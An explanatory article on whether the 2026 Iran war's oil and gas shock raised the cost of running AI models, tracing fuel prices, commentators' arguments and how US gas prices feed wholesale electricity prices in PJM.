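# The 2026 Iran war energy shock and the cost of AI inference

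## The war, the fuels it disrupted and what inference is

The 2026 Iran war energy shock is the rise in oil and gas prices that followed US and Israeli air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran responded by attacking merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, and within days tanker traffic there had fallen close to zero. Oil prices rose worldwide, and natural gas prices rose in Europe and Asia. The shock affects artificial intelligence (AI) because AI models run in data centers, buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity, and much of the world's electricity comes from burning gas.

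### Training and inference

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a set of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, thousands of chips process huge quantities of text for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the numbers until the model predicts the text well. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' requests. A company pays for training before the model earns anything, but it pays for inference with every request, so the inference bill grows with use.

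Every answer uses electricity because the chips have to compute it anew. A model generates text in tokens, which are pieces about as long as a short word. For each token, the chips fetch the model's numbers from memory and do roughly two arithmetic operations with each number they use. If a model uses 100 billion numbers per token, a 500-token answer takes about 100 trillion operations. Nearly all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, and the fans, pumps and chillers that remove the heat use more electricity. One chip can process many users' requests at once, so a short answer accounts for very little electricity. Long answers use more, as do models that generate pages of reasoning before they reply.

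### What passes through the Strait of Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz lies between Iran and Oman and is 34 kilometers wide at its narrowest. Before the war, tankers carried around 20 million barrels of oil a day through it, mainly from Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Iraq and Qatar. That was about 20 percent of the world's oil supply, according to MarineLink's *As Global Stockpiles Dry Up, US EIA Rises Oil Price Forecast* (2026), and about a quarter of the oil that travels by sea. In 2024, 84 percent of the crude went to Asia. China received a third of its oil through the strait.

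About 20 percent of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) took the same route. LNG is natural gas chilled until it turns liquid, so that ships can carry it. Most of the LNG leaving the Gulf comes from Qatar, which supplies 12 to 14 percent of the LNG that Europe buys.

Some oil can bypass the strait. Saudi Arabia, for example, can pump crude through its East-West pipeline to Yanbu, a port on the Red Sea. Qatar's LNG cannot bypass the strait, because the plants that liquefy the gas are on the Gulf coast and the LNG can leave only by ship.

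### From the first strikes to the June memorandum

The world benchmark for oil prices is Brent, a crude from the North Sea priced in dollars per barrel. It has a futures price and a spot price, which diverged in 2026. News reports mostly give the futures price, which traders agree on today for oil delivered a month or two later. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, uses the spot price, which buyers pay for cargoes available soon.

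Brent averaged $69 in 2025, and forecasters expected it to fall in 2026. The February edition of the EIA's monthly *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast an average of $58 for the year. But tension over Iran was already raising prices. Brent futures ended January at about $70 and stood at $72.48 on the eve of the war.

The strikes of 28 February killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at US bases in the Gulf states, and its Revolutionary Guards boarded and attacked merchant ships and laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz. On 4 March Iran declared the strait closed. It later let through ships from countries it considered friendly, but most shipowners still avoided the passage. Insurance rates for the passage rose four- to sixfold in a week. By late April about 2,000 ships were stranded in the Gulf.

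Gulf producers that could not ship their oil had to stop pumping it. The October edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) estimated that these "shut-ins" peaked in May at 10.9 million barrels a day. The seven producers in that estimate had pumped 25.2 million barrels a day in February, so more than two-fifths of their output had stopped.

Brent futures passed $100 on 8 March for the first time since 2022 and reached almost $120 on 9 March before falling back. The EIA (2026) put that day's close at $94, about 50 percent above the price at the start of the year. On 10 March, the agency raised its forecast for the 2026 average to $79 (EIA, 2026). Futures then climbed to a close of $118.35 on 31 March. Seven months later, that was still the highest close of the year, according to Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Fell 7.63% to Settle at $104.77* (2026).

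On 8 April the US and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire, which was to reopen the strait. Brent fell more than 13 percent that day, to $94.75. But Iran kept restricting traffic, and talks in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April ended without a deal. On 13 April the US Navy began a blockade, stopping ships going to or from Iranian ports. For a few weeks the price followed the diplomacy almost day by day. Brent dropped 9 percent to $90.38 on 17 April, when Iran declared the strait open. Iran closed it again the next day because the US kept its blockade in place. Brent briefly reached $126 on 30 April, after President Trump threatened to maintain the blockade until Iran made a deal.

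The two governments signed a memorandum to end the war on 17 June, and the US lifted its blockade the next day. On 20 June Iran said it had closed the strait again over Israeli strikes in Lebanon. But tankers were moving, and on 24 June Brent closed at $73.74, within about a dollar of its level before the war.

### The second blockade and the autumn peak

The calm lasted about three weeks. In early July Iran struck several commercial ships in the strait, and the crew of one LNG carrier, the Al Rekayyat, abandoned ship. The truce collapsed on 8 July. The US reinstated its blockade on 14 July and still had it in place in early December.

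This second phase of the war raised the average price more than the first did. Spot Brent averaged $91 in August, $7 more than in July. The September edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) attributed the increase partly to the renewed blockade and new US sanctions. Attacks on Saudi shipments through the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, had also helped cut exports from Yanbu, on Saudi Arabia's alternative route, by about half in a month. Brent futures rose back above $100 on 9 September. *Brent crude oil rises above $100 a barrel as Middle East conflict intensifies* (Somasekhar, 2026) described that day's strikes on tankers, by both Iran and the US, as the biggest wave of attacks on shipping since the war began.

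Attacks on the East-West pipeline itself then halted its flow. The EIA estimates that it had been carrying more than 5 million barrels a day for export. Buyers rushed to buy any oil they could get quickly, and the daily spot price reached $131 on 15 September. The pipeline was partly back in service by 22 September, but the price still averaged $114 for the month.

Prices were higher still in October, when spot Brent averaged $124, according to *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti*, a report on the EIA's November outlook by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. That was the highest monthly average since July 2022 after adjusting for inflation, and it was above any futures closing price up to that point in the year. Oil for immediate delivery had become much scarcer than oil for later delivery, so accounts of the October market could differ considerably depending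 on whether they quoted spot or futures prices.

Oil prices peaked in the autumn even though Gulf production was recovering. Shut-ins fell from 10.9 million barrels a day in May to 4.8 million in September and 2.5 million in October. In the week ending 18 October, Middle Eastern oil exports by all routes were above their pre-war level, although flows through Hormuz were still about 18 percent below it. One explanation, from the outlook that Anadolu Ajansı summarized, is that the world had been drawing down its stocks, by an average of 1.2 million barrels a day in the third quarter, while attacks on tankers, a shortage of ships and higher freight costs made each delivery more expensive. A very tight diesel market added to the demand for crude.

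Prices fell in November as traders began to expect a surplus. Futures dropped 7.6 percent on 2 November alone, to $104.77. MarineLink's *Oil Prices Rise on Hormuz Vessel Attacks* (2026) reports that they were at $89.82 by 24 November, after touching their lowest level since August earlier that day. Projectiles had hit three ships in the strait the day before, which suggests that traders had largely stopped treating each attack as a threat to supply.

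Early December brought a partial reversal. Iran's Revolutionary Guards reported mine strikes on three tankers and, shortly afterwards, said that two tankers had caught fire after striking mines on the night of 1 December. Brent rose by more than $4 that day and closed at $95.43 the next, according to AsiaOne's *Oil extends rally as mounting attacks on Gulf shipping raise supply concerns* (2026). But preliminary tracking data cited in Pan's *Oil extends rally as attacks on Gulf shipping mount* (2026) put the Gulf's November oil exports at more than 80 percent of their pre-war level.

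In October the EIA forecast that Brent would average $96 in 2026, and in November it raised the forecast to a little over $97. Both figures are about 40 percent above the 2025 average and about two-thirds above the $58 that the agency had forecast in February. The February forecast is probably the better baseline for measuring the war's effect, because oil was on course to get cheaper without the war. The agency expects the price to fall in 2027, but only to an average of about $86.

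### Oil and natural gas as fuels

These are all oil prices, which are a poor guide to the price of electricity. Oil and natural gas are often found together, and the war disrupted shipments of both through the same strait, but they have different uses and trade in different markets.

Tankers can carry oil to almost any port, so a shortage in one place raises the price almost everywhere. Most oil goes into vehicles, ships, aircraft and chemicals. Gas is much harder to move. It needs either a pipeline or an LNG chain, which consists of a plant to liquefy it, special ships to carry it and a terminal to turn it back into gas. These are expensive and slow to build, and when they are full, no more gas can move, however large the price difference. Gas prices can therefore differ widely between regions. In 2026 the US benchmark, Henry Hub, stayed near its 2025 level while European and Asian buyers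 paid more.

Power plants burn a lot of gas and very little oil. The EIA forecasts that in 2026 natural gas will supply 40 percent of US electricity, wind, solar and hydropower together 25 percent, nuclear power 18 percent, and coal 16 percent. All other sources, including oil, will supply about 1 percent. Oil-fired plants supply a larger share of electricity on islands and in some oil-producing countries, but large data centers mostly draw on grids that use little oil.

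American heating bills show how separate the two markets are. In the same October forecast, households that heat with gas or propane spend less this winter than last, on average, while the roughly 3 percent of households that mainly use heating oil face prices more than 30 percent higher.

An oil shock can still reach gas buyers after a delay, because many long-term LNG contracts, especially in Asia, tie the price of gas to the price of oil. Data centers also keep diesel generators for power cuts, and diesel became very expensive, with the US retail price averaging $6.29 a gallon in September. But those generators run only for tests and emergencies, and their fuel costs little compared with the grid electricity that a data center uses all year. An oil price of $95 or $131 is therefore weak evidence about the cost of running an AI model. Gas prices are more closely linked to that cost, though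 how closely depends on where the data center is.

For AI companies, this raises the question of whether, and where, the war made the electricity used to generate each answer more expensive. It also matters how large any increase was, and whether the companies that sell the answers paid for it or someone else did.

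## What commentators argued in March and April 2026

Within two weeks of the first strikes, analysts and columnists were warning that the war would make AI more expensive to run. The warning applied most to companies that answer requests from very large numbers of people, and above all to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which claimed 900 million weekly users. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

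1. The war raised fuel prices.
2. Dearer fuel raises the price of electricity in the places where AI models run.
3. Electricity is a large part of the cost of inference.
4. The company that sells the AI service bears the increase.
5. That company can neither absorb the increase nor charge its customers more.

The size of the strain depends on every step. As a made-up example, suppose electricity accounts for a tenth of the cost of inference and its price rises 30 percent. Inference then costs 3 percent more. If the owner of the data center absorbs half of the increase, the AI company pays 1.5 percent more.

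Few commentators made the whole argument. Most asserted one or two of its premises while arguing for something else, and some of them rejected another premise.

### From fuel to electricity

Hardly anyone disputed premise 1. Oil had passed $100 a barrel, and by late March European and British gas cost over 70 percent more than before the war, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). Part of the gas shortage looked likely to last. The world's largest LNG plant, Ras Laffan in Qatar, had stopped production on 2 March. Qatari officials said later attacks had done damage there that would take years to repair, the Financial Times reported in *How the Iran war could derail the AI boom*.

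Premise 2 was more contentious, and some versions of it wrongly started from the price of oil rather than gas. In Fierce Network's *Iran conflict puts global data centers at risk*, Jack Gold, who runs the technology analysis firm J. Gold Associates, argued that soaring oil prices would raise power costs for data centers around the world. The same month, The Information, a technology news site, saw no direct link between oil prices and power costs, because so little electricity comes from oil. Gold's conclusion could still be right, but only where gas prices had also risen.

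The Financial Times argued that foreign demand would push up gas and energy prices in the United States, where most AI data centers are. It said American exporters were rushing to sell LNG to Europe and Asia, where shortages had raised the price.

Reed Blakemore, director of research and programs at the Atlantic Council think tank's Global Energy Center, described the same mechanism but expected it to work slowly. In a 10 March interview with The Verge, published as *How the spiraling Iran conflict could affect data centers and electricity costs* (Calma, 2026), Blakemore said a short war would not bring US electricity prices to a crisis point because Americans trade most of their gas within their own region. A long war, Blakemore said, would give exporters a reason to ship more gas abroad, and the tight world market would eventually raise US gas prices and then electricity prices. Blakemore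 thought this would take months, whereas changes in oil prices would take effect in weeks.

A month later, Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, gave a reason to doubt even the slower version. American LNG plants were already exporting as much as they could before the war, according to its *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), so higher bids from abroad could not raise US gas prices in the short run, and those prices had been stable.

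This directly contradicts the Financial Times. It contradicts Blakemore less, because both accounts allow for the United States eventually exporting more. They differ over how soon that would happen, which depends on how quickly American companies can add export capacity.

Paul Kedrosky, an investor and research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested that US data centers could suffer even without a rise in US fuel prices. In remarks first reported by Time and repeated by The American Bazaar, he said that most of these data centers might see no immediate cost increase, but that companies could move computing work to the United States from places where power had become expensive. The queue for new American capacity was already immense, so the extra demand could clog the whole system. Epoch AI saw the same shift as a relief, with the United States eventually taking in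 data centers diverted from Europe and Asia, though it conceded that suitable sites with grid connections might run short. In Kedrosky's scenario, scarcity makes computing power expensive, so a price rise would not by itself be evidence for premise 2.

Fewer commentators disputed the premise outside the United States. Bo An, a computer scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told Fortune (2026) that the main effect on Asia would be higher costs for developing AI infrastructure. In *The Iran War*, Palit (2026) expected more expensive energy for data centers in India and elsewhere in Asia, and more concern about the coal that powers them. Epoch AI agreed that the closure of the strait had significantly raised electricity costs in much of Europe and Asia, but not in mainland China, which gets only about 3 percent of its electricity from gas, compared with 30 to 40 percent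 in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

### How large a cost

Commentators gave very different estimates of electricity's share of costs. The Financial Times put it at roughly half of a data center's operating expenses. The trade publication Capacity cited an analysis by the British industry body TechUK in which energy typically accounts for up to 60 percent of a facility's operating costs. But Blakemore called electricity "a relatively marginal proportion" of the cost of building and operating a data center, and Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry* put energy at an estimated 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing a model.

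These figures can all be true because they are shares of different totals. Operating expenses exclude the cost of the building and, usually, of the chips, which are very expensive. Blakemore's total includes construction. Transformer's figure is for developing models, so it covers training and is of little use for estimating the cost of answering users afterwards. None of the four is a share of the cost of inference, which premise 3 depends on. If chips make up most of an AI company's bill, a reader who took the 50 or 60 percent as a share of that bill would overestimate the effect of the war many times over.

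Blakemore argued that because the share was low, data center companies would keep buying electricity at the higher price, but households would find it harder to pay their bills and would blame the data centers. Public opposition was already slowing construction in much of the country, as The Information also noted.

### Who would pay

Gold put premise 4 as a question, asking whether a cloud provider whose customer has signed a long-term contract would "have to eat those additional costs" or whether the contract would let it charge more. Fierce Network added that seven companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, had just signed a pledge to negotiate special electricity rates for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades the centers required. The pledge could make a long war more expensive for these companies, although it had no enforcement terms.

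Parmy Olson, a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, gave the fullest answer in a piece that The Star reprinted on 26 March as *How the Iran war could split the AI boom in two*. Olson concluded that companies like OpenAI would escape most of the damage, but warned that surging energy costs could make data centers "far more expensive to run".

Olson divided the industry into an enormously expensive infrastructure business and a cheaper software business. The infrastructure belongs mainly to the hyperscalers, very large owners of data centers such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon. The software comes from AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop and sell the models. The labs need data centers but, in Olson's account, face energy costs less directly than the owners do. Olson granted that the daily costs of inference add up, especially for OpenAI, which claims 900 million weekly users,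 but considered this load easier to manage than training, which the column described as much more energy intensive and which the labs could postpone.

Olson argued that the hyperscalers had more to fear because their $1.15 trillion construction program relied on cheap, reliable energy, especially natural gas. Gas supplies about 40 percent of the power for US data centers. The column did not separate American gas prices from European ones. If Epoch AI was right that American prices had not changed, this part of Olson's argument is much weaker for data centers in the United States.

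Olson thought that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, might be the most exposed company. It sells mainly to hyperscalers and has no cloud subscription revenue to offset a fall in orders. Its chips come from Taiwan, where chip factories need helium and most of it comes from Qatar. A planned sale of 70,000 advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had also become uncertain. Epoch AI was much less worried about the chip business, because its profits were large enough to pay for more expensive power and Nvidia could cut prices for struggling customers. High profit margins only partly address Olson's concern, which was mostly about how many chips Nvidia would sell.

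Jeremy Beaufils, who heads a research program on digital disruption at the French business school ESSEC, took a different view of the labs in a 23 March commentary for Power Magazine, *AI's Energy Problem Was Here Before the War. It Will Stay After*. He argued that AI providers have to forecast energy costs years ahead when they set the price of a token, and that when those costs swing, they must accept lower margins or pass the swings on to customers who cannot absorb them either. The commentary comes closest to containing the whole chain, though it gives no figure for premise 3.

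Beaufils argued that the energy risk falls on whoever sets the token price, while Olson argued that it falls on whoever owns the data center. The two views agree for Microsoft and Google, which do both, but they conflict for a lab that rents its computing power, where who bears the risk depends on the rental contract. Olson's use of the word "directly" is also consistent with owners raising the rent later.

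### Prices that were already too low

Beaufils was also the main source for premise 5. The commentary's central claim is that AI prices did not cover costs even before the war, and that investors were paying the difference. The evidence was mostly OpenAI's projected cash burn of $14 billion in 2026, which Beaufils took from the news site Axios. But cash burn includes spending on training and expansion, so it does not by itself show that each answer sells for less than it costs to generate.

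Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) gave more direct support, describing low-cost consumer subscriptions as among the most heavily subsidized. Businesses used them too, and 28 percent of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products in February went through personal plans, according to the spending-management company Ramp. Axios compared the subsidies to the venture capital that once kept Uber rides cheap, and expected them to end the same way.

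This supports only half of premise 5. A company that already loses money on a subscription has little room to absorb a new cost. But Axios and Beaufils expected the labs to raise prices, because OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to go public and new shareholders would want profits. Beaufils advised businesses to check whether they could cope if computing costs doubled or tripled, which assumes that the labs can charge more.

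Another objection in Olson's column was that geopolitical uncertainty was unlikely to make business clients cancel their contracts, since they hoped AI would make them more efficient in a difficult economy. Loyal clients would make it easier to raise prices, although fixed-price contracts would delay the increase.

Beaufils also held that unpredictable energy costs do more harm than high ones, because a business can plan around a high but stable price. A longer version of the commentary, on the newsletter digitaldisruptionchair, distinguished operators that have nuclear or steady renewable power at predictable prices from those that depend on electricity linked to gas. By that reasoning, the war could hurt one data center owner without affecting a neighboring one.

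### The argument from debt and interest rates

Some of the most alarming forecasts of the spring depended on the cost of borrowing rather than the cost of inference. The Information argued that higher oil prices can raise inflation, which leads central banks to raise interest rates, so an industry that borrows heavily to build data centers pays more for its debt. Transformer judged this increase in financing costs to be the war's most important effect on AI companies. Heather Stewart, writing in The Guardian on 5 April, also stressed the industry's debt and its unproven business model.

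The Bank of England recorded that the yield on 10-year US government bonds had already risen by 0.47 percentage points since the war began. Its committee considered the share prices of US companies focused on AI "particularly stretched", and thought the war could deepen investors' doubts about them because chip production and data centers use so much energy.

Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global Visible Alpha, which compiles analysts' forecasts, told Reuters that persistently high oil prices could force Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to revise their AI spending plans and bring a "really meaningful correction in all equity markets". Before the war, the four companies had planned to spend about $635 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $383 billion in 2025. None had yet signaled a cut.

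The insurer Allianz had been less worried a few days earlier. Its *AI capex cycle* acknowledged that US technology investment has tended to fall when energy prices move sharply, but expected the hyperscalers' cash reserves and market dominance to protect their spending, at least for the time being. The limited evidence available in March favored Allianz. The Information reported that Amazon sold roughly $50 billion of bonds without difficulty in the second week of the war. But Otto had warned about oil prices that stayed high, and two weeks was too short to test that warning.

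Robert Staiger, chief economist of the World Trade Organization (WTO), also made the warning conditional on energy prices staying high all year. He said "that could put a crimp on the AI boom", because a few very large firms were doing most of the investing and the technology had yet to prove how much it could deliver. Gizmodo reported the remark under a much stronger headline, *Higher Oil Prices From Trump’s Iran War Risk Killing the AI Boom*.

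In the WTO's own forecast, AI mainly offset the war's effect on trade. Staiger estimated in *AI investment and Middle East conflict shape outlook for global trade* that lasting high oil prices would cut growth in world goods trade in 2026 by half a percentage point, from 1.9 to about 1.4 percent. Demand for AI-related goods would add half a point if it stayed at its 2025 level.

Neither Otto nor Staiger claimed that electricity would make each chatbot answer much more expensive. Their warnings could come true even if premise 3 were false, and a fall in the stock market would not be evidence that inference had become more expensive to run.

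### Epoch AI's assessment

Epoch AI published its article on 10 April, two days after the first ceasefire. It examined what would happen to AI if the strait stayed closed for many more months, and rated the risk to each part of the industry.

| Part of the industry | How the war could disrupt it | Risk of disruption | Importance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Energy, helium | Low | Critically high |
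| Data centers in the US | Energy | Low | High |
| Data centers in Europe and Asia, outside the Gulf | Energy | Medium | Medium |
| Data centers in the Gulf states | Direct attacks, geopolitical risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf states | Lost oil and gas revenue, caution among investors | High | Medium to high |

The article concluded that even a long closure would not be "a huge deal" for the industry unless the war escalated dramatically. It called its claims tentative, and its author disclaimed expertise in war, diplomacy, and oil and gas.

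The medium rating for Europe and Asia mostly concerns data centers that had not yet been built. Once a company has paid for the building and the chips, only an enormous rise in electricity prices would make it shut them down. But an energy crisis that added 10 to 20 percent to total costs could stop some planned projects, especially those of financially weak neoclouds, which are newer, smaller companies that rent out AI chips.

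The ratings therefore measure the risk of disruption, not the cost of inference. A data center in Germany or Japan could run without interruption and still have a much larger electricity bill. The low rating for the United States is more relevant to inference costs, because it is based on the claim that American gas prices had not risen.

Epoch AI and Olson both thought the war endangered investment from the Gulf, but they also disagreed about which companies this threatened most. Olson concluded that the hyperscalers had the most to lose from the changed financial landscape, and the labs less. Epoch AI expected the hyperscalers to keep building with their own cash flows and money from the bond market. It thought a loss of Gulf funding could instead affect OpenAI and Anthropic in the near term, with potentially many billions of dollars at stake.

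## How fuel prices reach US electricity prices

Premise 2, that higher fuel prices raise electricity prices where AI models run, matters most in the United States. Gas affects electricity prices there more than you would expect from its 40 percent share of generation, because of how grids set prices.

### The marginal plant

The wholesale electricity price is what generators receive for the power they sell to the grid, in dollars per megawatt-hour (MWh). One MWh is slightly more than an average American home uses in a month. In much of the country, an auction sets the price. Power plant owners tell the grid operator how much they can generate in a given hour and the lowest price they will accept. The operator takes the cheapest offers first and continues until supply matches demand. The last plant it needs is called the marginal plant, and every plant running in that hour receives that plant's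 price, even if its owner offered to sell for less.

Suppose a grid needs 100 units of power. Wind, solar, hydroelectric and nuclear plants offer 45 units at $10 or less each, and coal plants offer 15 units at $22. Gas plants offer another 60 units at $25 to $45, depending on how efficient the plants are. The operator needs 40 of those 60, and the last one costs $35, so all 100 units sell for $35 each. If gas prices rise and the marginal plant's owner asks for $42, all 100 units sell for $42, including the 60 that use no gas.

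Gas plants are often marginal because they cost more to run than wind, solar or nuclear plants and can change their output quickly as demand changes. Gas costs therefore strongly affect prices in PJM, the grid that serves 13 states between the mid-Atlantic coast and the Midwest and has the country's densest cluster of data centers, in northern Virginia. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, breaks the average electricity price down by cause. In the first half of 2025, the cost of gas accounted for 47 percent of the price and the cost of coal for 7 percent. Oil accounted for almost 5 percent, although it generates very little of the power, because oil-fired plants run in the most expensive hours.

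### From a gas price to a power price

An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas to generate one MWh. In October the EIA forecast that gas at Henry Hub, the US benchmark, would average $3.48 per MMBtu in 2026. At that price the fuel for one MWh costs about $24, and each $1 increase in the gas price adds $7. Older plants burn more gas per MWh, so their costs rise faster. Monitoring Analytics used a rate of 8 MMBtu per MWh for the plants that ran in PJM during a storm in late January, and at that rate each $1 increase adds $8.

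If American gas had doubled in price, as European and Asian gas did early in the war, the marginal plant's fuel would have cost another $24 per MWh. That would have raised wholesale electricity prices, which averaged about $47 per MWh in 2025, by around half in the hours when gas plants set the price. Data centers without fixed-price contracts would have paid much more for electricity.

The price of American gas more than doubled briefly in January 2026, before the war. Late that month, Winter Storm Fern raised demand for heating across much of the country and froze wells, which cut production. The Henry Hub price averaged $7.72 for the month, up 81 percent from December, and reached a daily record of $30.72 on 23 January, according to the EIA. At the record price, the fuel for one MWh costs $215. Traders expected the shortage to pass quickly. On 28 January, gas for delivery in February cost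 $7.46, and gas for March cost half as much.

### Why the war barely moved American gas prices

Epoch AI had expected little effect on US gas prices because the country's LNG export plants were already running at capacity. When they are, a higher price in Europe or Japan raises the seller's profit on each cargo but does not divert more gas from American power plants.

Yet US LNG exports then grew. In October the EIA expected them to average 18 billion cubic feet a day in 2026, up from 15 billion in 2025. The existing plants may well have been full in March, but companies were opening new ones. Before the war, the EIA's *We expect Henry Hub natural gas spot prices to fall slightly* (2026) named three that would add to exports in 2026 and 2027: Plaquemines LNG, an expansion at Corpus Christi, and Golden Pass. Companies had made most of their investment in these plants before the war, so much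 of the growth would have happened anyway.

Gas exports grew faster than expected. In January the EIA forecast that they would rise by 1.3 billion cubic feet a day in 2026, and by September it had raised that forecast to 2.3 billion. Part of the difference may be due to owners running their export plants harder to sell into an expensive world market. But the extra billion cubic feet a day is only about 1 percent of US gas production, which was also rising. Over the summer, the Permian Basin, in Texas and New Mexico, and the Haynesville region, in Texas and Louisiana, produced enough gas that the EIA expected the amount in storage at the start of winter to be 5 percent above the five-year average.

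Expensive oil may have helped keep natural gas cheap, the opposite of the effect commentators feared. Much of the gas from the Permian comes out of the ground with oil, so companies that drill for oil there produce more gas whether or not they want it. In February the EIA forecast US crude production of 13.3 million barrels a day for 2027, and by October it had raised that forecast to 14.3 million. The agency does not, however, attribute low gas prices to the war in this way.

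Summer was a good test, because power plants burned unusually large amounts of gas while exports were high. Gas-fired plants generated a record 722 billion kilowatt-hours in the four months through September, 4 percent more than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *US natural gas power generation hits summer record, EIA says* (2026). Henry Hub prices still averaged only $2.93 from June to August, 6 percent below the same months of 2025, according to EIA figures reported in Enerdata's *US Henry Hub gas prices declined by 6% despite record summer heat* (2026).

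### The case that exports tie American prices to the world's

*US energy prices were set to rise long before the Iran war*, published by the London policy institute Chatham House on 11 March 2026, argued that exports would make American gas more expensive because LNG plants compete with domestic buyers for it. In 2025 exports were the fastest-growing use of American gas and took 14.1 percent of it, more than either households or commercial buildings. Chatham House expected the war to push exports to their maximum, and thought a long war could encourage companies to build more export plants. It also expected new supply to be costly because pipelines from the cheapest gas regions were full. Additional gas would have to come from deeper, more expensive regions such as Haynesville, where producers need nearly twice the price to break even.

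This contradicts the account of full export plants less than it might seem to. Chatham House also wrote that US prices had reacted less than foreign ones because of "export constraints". Its claim was about the following years, when there would be more export plants.

Exports have since grown at least as fast as in the forecast Chatham House cited, which put them 50 percent higher in 2027 than in 2024. The EIA's September figures imply an increase of 56 percent. Chatham House also cited a projection that gas would cost 60 percent more in 2026 than in 2024, which is close to what happened. But the average price had already risen from $2.19 in 2024 to $3.53 in 2025, so the increase came before the war, and the extra exports of 2026 have not added to it.

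The weak point in the argument was supply. In its February outlook, the EIA expected new Permian pipelines to open in the second half of 2026, which would let producers sell more of the cheap gas that Chatham House described as trapped. A slower effect remains possible, because foreign prices will have more influence on American ones if export capacity grows faster than production. Marcellus Drilling News' *US LNG Feedgas Hits New All-Time High of 21.8 Bcf on Saturday* (2026) reported that US LNG plants took in a record 21.8 billion cubic feet of gas on 14 November, over 12 percent more than a year earlier. On 1 December, the government allowed the Corpus Christi plant to export 15.45 percent more, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Approves Additional LNG Exports from Corpus Christi LNG* (2026). Reed Blakemore of the Atlantic Council had expected the effect on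 American prices to take months, and nine months after the first strikes there was no sign of it in the price.

### Forecasts before and after the strikes

The EIA's monthly forecasts give some idea of what gas would have cost without the war.

| Date of EIA forecast | Average Henry Hub price in 2026 ($/MMBtu) | Average Henry Hub price in 2027 ($/MMBtu) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | 3.46 | 4.59 |
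| 10 February, after Winter Storm Fern | 4.31 | 4.38 |
| 7 April, after the war began | 3.67 | 3.59 |
| 12 May | 3.50 | 3.18 |
| 9 September | 3.43 | 3.28 |
| 6 October | 3.48 | 3.16 |

The February forecast was a reasonable guide to oil prices in a year without war, but it was too high for gas. The agency had just raised its gas forecast by a quarter after the storm, and it expected depleted stores to keep prices up for much of the year. Using that forecast as the baseline would misleadingly suggest that the war made gas cheaper. The January gas forecast avoids this problem and is within two cents of October's.

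Even the October figure overstates what power plants paid during the war because it includes January's average of $7.72. The forecast implies an average of about $3.09 for the rest of the year.

The forecasts for 2027 changed more. In January the EIA expected the price to rise by a third in 2027 because new LNG plants would increase demand faster than producers could increase supply, which is essentially Chatham House's mechanism. The agency then lowered that forecast in nearly every outlook the table covers. *EIA Nov. STEO Cuts 2027 Henry Hub Price to $2.88* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) reports that the latest outlook, of 10 November, lowered it again, to $2.88. The agency also expected an average of $2.87 from November through March, 16 percent below its forecast a month earlier, after a warm start to November left more gas in storage.

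The war may still have had some effect, because American gas might have been somewhat cheaper without the additional exports. But any effect was too small to stop the price from falling below its 2025 level.

### Why wholesale power became dearer anyway

In October, the EIA forecast that US wholesale power would average $52 per MWh in 2026, 11 percent more than in 2025, even though fuel prices alone should have made electricity slightly cheaper. Someone who knew only about the war and the electricity price could easily take the increase as confirmation of premise 2.

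Gas prices do not explain the 11 percent increase in the electricity price, which is about $5 per MWh. At the worked example's 7 MMBtu of gas per MWh, the gas price would have to rise by more than 70 cents per MMBtu to cause that increase. The forecast has the gas price falling by 5 cents per MMBtu, which would reduce the cost of a MWh by about 35 cents.

The EIA attributes the increase mainly to extreme weather, including Winter Storm Fern and an unusually hot summer. Very cold or hot weather raises demand, so operators have to use more expensive plants, and a few hours at very high prices can noticeably raise the year's average. The summer increase was somewhat unexpected. On 8 July, more than four months into the war, *US wholesale power prices to decline 8% this summer* (Walton, 2026) reported that the agency expected wholesale prices to be lower than in the previous summer.

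Expected price changes also vary much more by region than the national average suggests. The agency described prices at most trading hubs as relatively stable, but it expected a 23 percent fall at Mid-Columbia, the hub for the Pacific Northwest, where dams supply much of the power, and a 41 percent rise in PJM. A nationwide rise in gas prices could not easily produce such different results. The increase in PJM matters most for AI because PJM serves the data centers in northern Virginia.

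Monthly PJM costs published by Monitoring Analytics show the timing. In the table below, "energy" is roughly the wholesale price discussed so far. The total also includes transmission and capacity, which is a payment to owners for keeping their plants available when the grid needs them, so the totals cannot be compared with the EIA's $52.

| Month | Energy cost in PJM ($/MWh) | Total wholesale cost in PJM ($/MWh) |
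|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 55.61 | 92.21 |
| January 2026 | 155.39 | 191.00 |
| February | 82.05 | 119.77 |
| March | 40.38 | 85.12 |
| April | 44.02 | 91.42 |
| May | 45.27 | 91.71 |
| June | 50.49 | 91.84 |
| July | 86.90 | 124.30 |

The war began on February 28, 2026. By then, PJM's customers had already spent about half of what they would spend on energy in the first seven months of the year. In March, when Brent futures closed above $118, energy in PJM was cheaper than in any month since September 2025. It became expensive again only in July, with the summer heat.

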